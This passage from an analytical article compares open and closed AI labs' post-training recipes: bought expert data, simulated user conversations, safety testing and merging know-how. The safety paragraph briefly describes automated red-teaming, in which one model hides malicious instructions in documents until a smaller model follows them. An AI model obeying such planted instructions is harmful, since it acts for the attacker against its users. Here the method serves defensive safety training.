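The two ingredients marked "not reproduced" are in very different positions. No open project has tried to buy expert data on a closed lab's scale, so nobody has shown that it is hard to reproduce. NVIDIA's smaller purchases suggest that it would help. To improve Nemotron 3 Ultra at professional work, NVIDIA used tasks from the data company AfterQuery and example solutions produced by a strong model. The model's GDPval score rose from 28.9 to 46.7. The recipe doesn't separate the value of the tasks from that of the solutions, but an open developer with enough money could evidently buy both.

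Live feedback is a harder problem because a developer can't directly buy a large group of regular users. NVIDIA's substitute starts with real opening messages from Arena and WildChat. GLM-5 then writes the replies and plays the user, following strategies such as asking for clarification or challenging an assumption. This gives a model practice at long conversations, but it can't reveal a need or complaint that GLM-5 wouldn't think of. A developer with a popular service, such as Z.ai, would have to publish its users' feedback for its recipe to count as open, and privacy makes that difficult.

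### Secrecy and know-how

More money wouldn't show whether open projects can match closed labs on safety. Public recipes include repeated rounds of attack and repair. NVIDIA had one Nemotron model hide malicious instructions in documents and rewrite them until a smaller Nemotron model followed them, then used the successful attacks for training. On Ai2's safety tests, Olmo 3.1 scored 83.6, up from 68.8 before its extra reinforcement learning. The open-weight Qwen 3 32B scored 69.0 and the fully open K2-V2 scored 88.5, so fully open models don't seem to be less safe than open-weight models of similar size. Closed labs can also learn from attacks on their live services, but outsiders can't tell how much that adds. A closed lab could make the comparison easier by letting evaluators run the same safety tests with its filters off.

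Lack of know-how is a separate barrier from secrecy, because a team can have all the published methods and still not know how to combine them. Geng and Lambert describe a case in Olmo 3 where one version of SFT gave worse results than another before DPO but much better results after it. A team that perfected each stage separately would have chosen the wrong version. Geng and Lambert also found that faults multiplied at larger scale, and that fixing one training run took changes to several obscure software settings.

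NVIDIA had a similar experience with merging. It had trained its specialist models on different data than the main model, and merging them directly raised the BrowseComp web research score only from 31.0 to 33.0. After a short round of SFT on the specialists' data, merging raised it to 44.4. NVIDIA probably needed several failed attempts to find this fix, but any team can now copy it.

Even when labs publish their methods, open projects may not know which one to use. DeepSeek's merging method compares the probabilities of every possible next token, but NVIDIA found that this did worse on some agent tests than scoring only the token the model had written. The better choice may depend on the model or the tasks, so a team starting from a different base model would have to test both. Lambert also sees a general lack of frontier-quality recipes for adapting models to specialised work that academic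 benchmarks don't cover. In those areas, an open project has to do the early experiments itself, as the closed labs did.
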